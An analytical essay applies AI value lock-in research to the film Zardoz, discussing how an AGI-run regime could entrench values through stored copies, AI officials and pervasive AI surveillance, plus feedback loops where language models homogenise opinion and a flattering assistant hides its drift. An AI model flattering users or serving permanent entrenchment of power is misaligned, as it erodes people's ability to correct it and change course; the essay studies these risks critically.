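The Vortex's founders gave a machine an order, made the order almost impossible to take back, and left everyone inside bound by it. Some researchers who study the risks of AI have a theory, called value lock-in, of how something like this could happen to a whole civilisation. None of them seems to have applied it to *Zardoz*, and the main writings on lock-in don't discuss the film, so applying them to the Vortex goes beyond what they say. The closest published piece is *A Nietzschean Exploration of Zardoz (1974)* (2025), a blog essay that describes the Tabernacle as an omniscient AI but is mainly about nihilism.

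### How a civilisation could get stuck

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that value lock-in is possible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In the longer version, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they stress that their argument concerns what such AI would make feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to attempt lock-in.

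The argument for value lock-in starts with how values can be stored. The Bible's writers still influenced people thousands of years later, but nobody can ask them about a new technology. An AGI, or a computer emulation of a human brain, could preserve a whole outlook and answer questions about cases its makers never considered. Keeping several copies would protect the data from random damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a one per cent chance of being damaged, the chance that a majority are damaged is about three in ten thousand with three copies and about one in a hundred thousand with five. If the copies are also far apart, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

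Human officials have desires of their own, so a regime that wanted to last would replace them with AI that acted on the stored goals. The regime would have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version would be enough, because the AI would only need to be human-level and a dominant regime could ban any rival system that worked better. The AI might still drift from its goals as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could start several unchanged copies of the original whenever a hard case came up, brief each differently and have them discuss the answer. If some line of thought kept corrupting the copies, the regime could ban it, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology altogether.

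The regime must also survive interference. If it already dominated the world, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people and assign one to watch each person. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that kills plants, but computers running on nuclear power don't need plants. The main remaining threat is alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the regime.

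The paper presents the steps about storage and interference as solid. It is less certain that the AI could be kept faithful, since it can't rule out every source of drift. Its most confident claim is that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely without endangering itself. The Vortex has lasted about three centuries, a small fraction of that time.

The Tabernacle already does part of what the theory describes, since it stores whole minds and restores them after death. But it restores the Eternals with whatever doubts they have developed, so Frayn presumably comes back still longing to die. A regime that followed the theory would consult a copy of Frayn from three hundred years earlier. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.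 The Tabernacle's architect is still alive, but he has changed his mind, and the film mentions no earlier copy of him to consult.

### Four old causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilised governments in the past, and argue that each could become less of a threat. The Vortex has some kind of defence against all four.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a lasting regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime just by being visible. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders. The Vortex does, so it relies on a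 force field and on a false god who keeps them killing one another. The force field keeps the Exterminators out until the Tabernacle fails. But the Eternals need grain from outside, so they keep a way in, and Zed's memories of the Outlands excite some of them. This is roughly the danger Caplan describes, although here the outsiders are poorer and more miserable.

Ageing and death bring in new leaders and new generations with their own opinions. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The researcher Anders Sandberg, whom the essay also cites, found a much smaller effect, with the average dictator staying in power only about four years longer without ageing. The Vortex abolishes death and, after one generation of children, birth, and both stay abolished as long as the Tabernacle lasts. But this brings little stability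 because the people themselves keep changing, as the architect, Friend and Frayn all do.

New technology can favour new values. Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. According to the theory of value lock-in, this will stop once nothing important remains to invent, or once one coalition is so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker one overtake it. Invention has more or less ended in the Vortex, but an economic change still hurts the Eternals. Too few of them still work, and the switch to forced farming makes Zed doubt his god. A regime with an AI workforce would have avoided this, because its workers would not have become apathetic.

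In an internal rebellion, either a group that the regime depends on, such as the army, turns against it, or rebels win even though its supporters stay loyal. AI soldiers and officials would remove the first danger, and an overwhelming advantage in force would remove the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI than from people.

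The Eternals let Frayn do as he liked in the Outlands, and he bred and armed the man who destroyed them. The Tabernacle itself was loyal enough, unless it really did put the idea into Frayn's head. It recorded what he did, but in the novel a privacy rule protected the record. The Vortex therefore had the means for almost perfect surveillance but wasn't allowed to use them.

### Copies, votes and changed minds

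Finnveden and colleagues identify the weakness that Zed exploits. They write that a single authority that interprets the founding goals for everyone has advantages but is also a single point of failure, so they suggest having several authorities that settle their disagreements before anyone acts. MacAskill would store copies of the AI in several places. The novel mentions a Vortex Eight, so the founders could have kept a copy of the Tabernacle in another Vortex, but nothing in the story suggests that they did.

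MacAskill also describes how leaders could turn a short hold on power into a very long one, by using ten secure years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The Vortex's founders instead tried to settle everything at the start, and by giving up their own knowledge of the machine, they left nobody able to strengthen it as the community declined.

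The biggest difference is that the Eternals can still change their minds. MacAskill thinks that in a dictatorship with advanced AI, the population would probably approve of the regime, because the rulers would have designed them to. He also thinks people may become able to alter their own convictions, so a religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence. The founders came close to this when they had their memories erased, but they removed only the knowledge of how to destroy the Tabernacle, so the Eternals could still want to destroy it.

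Whether this counts as lock-in depends on the definition. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses the term for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The Vortex fits this definition well on a small scale. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the definition because it depends on who is able to change things, which is hard to tell for beings created to dislike certain changes. They say global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. MacAskill prefers their approach because it covers rulers who could change course but never will.

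Many of the Eternals, by contrast, would change course at once if they could. They are widely divided over whether to preserve, renew or destroy the Vortex, even though they meditate together every day. The film therefore shows a locked-in institution whose members no longer share its values.

The Tabernacle differs from the regime in the theory, even if it can be seen as the powerful actor in the Vortex and its values never change. The regime actively tries to stay in power, while the Tabernacle mostly carries out standing orders. It preserves the founders' instructions but does little to protect their purpose.

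The votes make the Vortex resemble something the theorists might approve of, though it is no less locked in. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every kind of change except a few that its members endorse, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that a regime could prevent revolutions and still let its people change the system by voting. The Vortex has roughly this design, except that its founders excluded death from the votes, and death is the subject on which many Eternals most want a say.

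### Objections to the theory

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. People change theirs within a single lifetime, and software that could last for ever tends to rot. The Eternals would illustrate his point well. His objection has less force against Finnveden and colleagues, who rely not only on immortality but also on resets, tests and majority votes among copies. Nobody knows whether those measures would keep a real AGI's values stable for a million years.

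Hanson also objects to MacAskill's proposal for institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while humanity reflects on them. He thinks such central powers could themselves cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. The Vortex is a reasonable example of this worry, since its founders also set out to protect civilisation from a catastrophe.

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, goes further and argues that no singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single ruling power, could keep its values or its unity for long. The essay argues that such a power changes the world and so undermines the assumptions behind its own values, as has happened to the American idea of liberty. Its parts also have different jobs and develop conflicting interests, and without an outside enemy to unite them, they end up fighting. The essay adds that the Machine Intelligence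 Research Institute spent twenty years looking for a mathematical design for an agent with provably stable values, and failed. It cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems and similar results as a sign that the task may be impossible.

The mathematical argument is the least convincing. Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove everything about itself, but a regime that keeps testing and restarting its AI may not need such a proof. The argument about a changing world would fail if the regime stopped the world from changing, which is a grim prospect.

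The argument about factions is harder to dismiss. Under the theory, AI systems aligned with a regime's goal would not set out to destabilise it, but that depends on solving the alignment problem. The film only partly supports the argument in the *Palladium* essay. The Eternals do split into factions, but most openly when an outsider threatens them, which is when the essay's argument implies they would unite.

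*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in the new situations that advanced AI creates, so an AI system would have to keep developing its values through contact with the world. The ban on death is a good example, because people who expected civilisation to collapse chose it, and it suits the bored Eternals of 2293 very badly. But the ban still lasted for centuries, so although the argument is a good reason not to lock values in, it is weaker evidence that lock-in is impossible.

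### Lock-in without a ruler

Lock-in might also happen without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn from what those people say next.

The theory's mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements and tells the AI their current belief. The AI combines these reports and sends back the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs, which compounds the error.

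The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability that they do is zero, and in numerical tests the group settled on a false number. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to pass this threshold, though according to the paper, people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows. The model leaves out conversation between people.

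Qiu and colleagues then had 100 simulated people, all played by a small language model, debate four topics from a Reddit forum. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had formed its view from theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The result is suggestive, but the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no fresh evidence about the world.

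To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree and measured diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. In their main test, which covered concepts to do with morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

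The better evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If newer versions feed people's recent opinions back to them, the trend in diversity should suddenly worsen on those dates. It did at all three switches the team could examine, although one result was weaker on other measures. When the team followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The team calls this early-stage evidence and says it isn't certain why the drops occur.

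*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar loop for a single user, which it calls the "trust trap". When an assistant matches its user's preferences, the user trusts it more and so relies on it more. Its growing influence then ties the user to the preferences it learnt in the past. A flattering assistant makes this worse because it hides the signs that its behaviour no longer matches what the user wants.

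The Eternals' beliefs haven't converged, even though the Vortex looks like an ideal place for such a loop. The Tabernacle has connected their minds and collected their votes for centuries, yet Friend and Consuella still disagree about whether the Vortex should exist.
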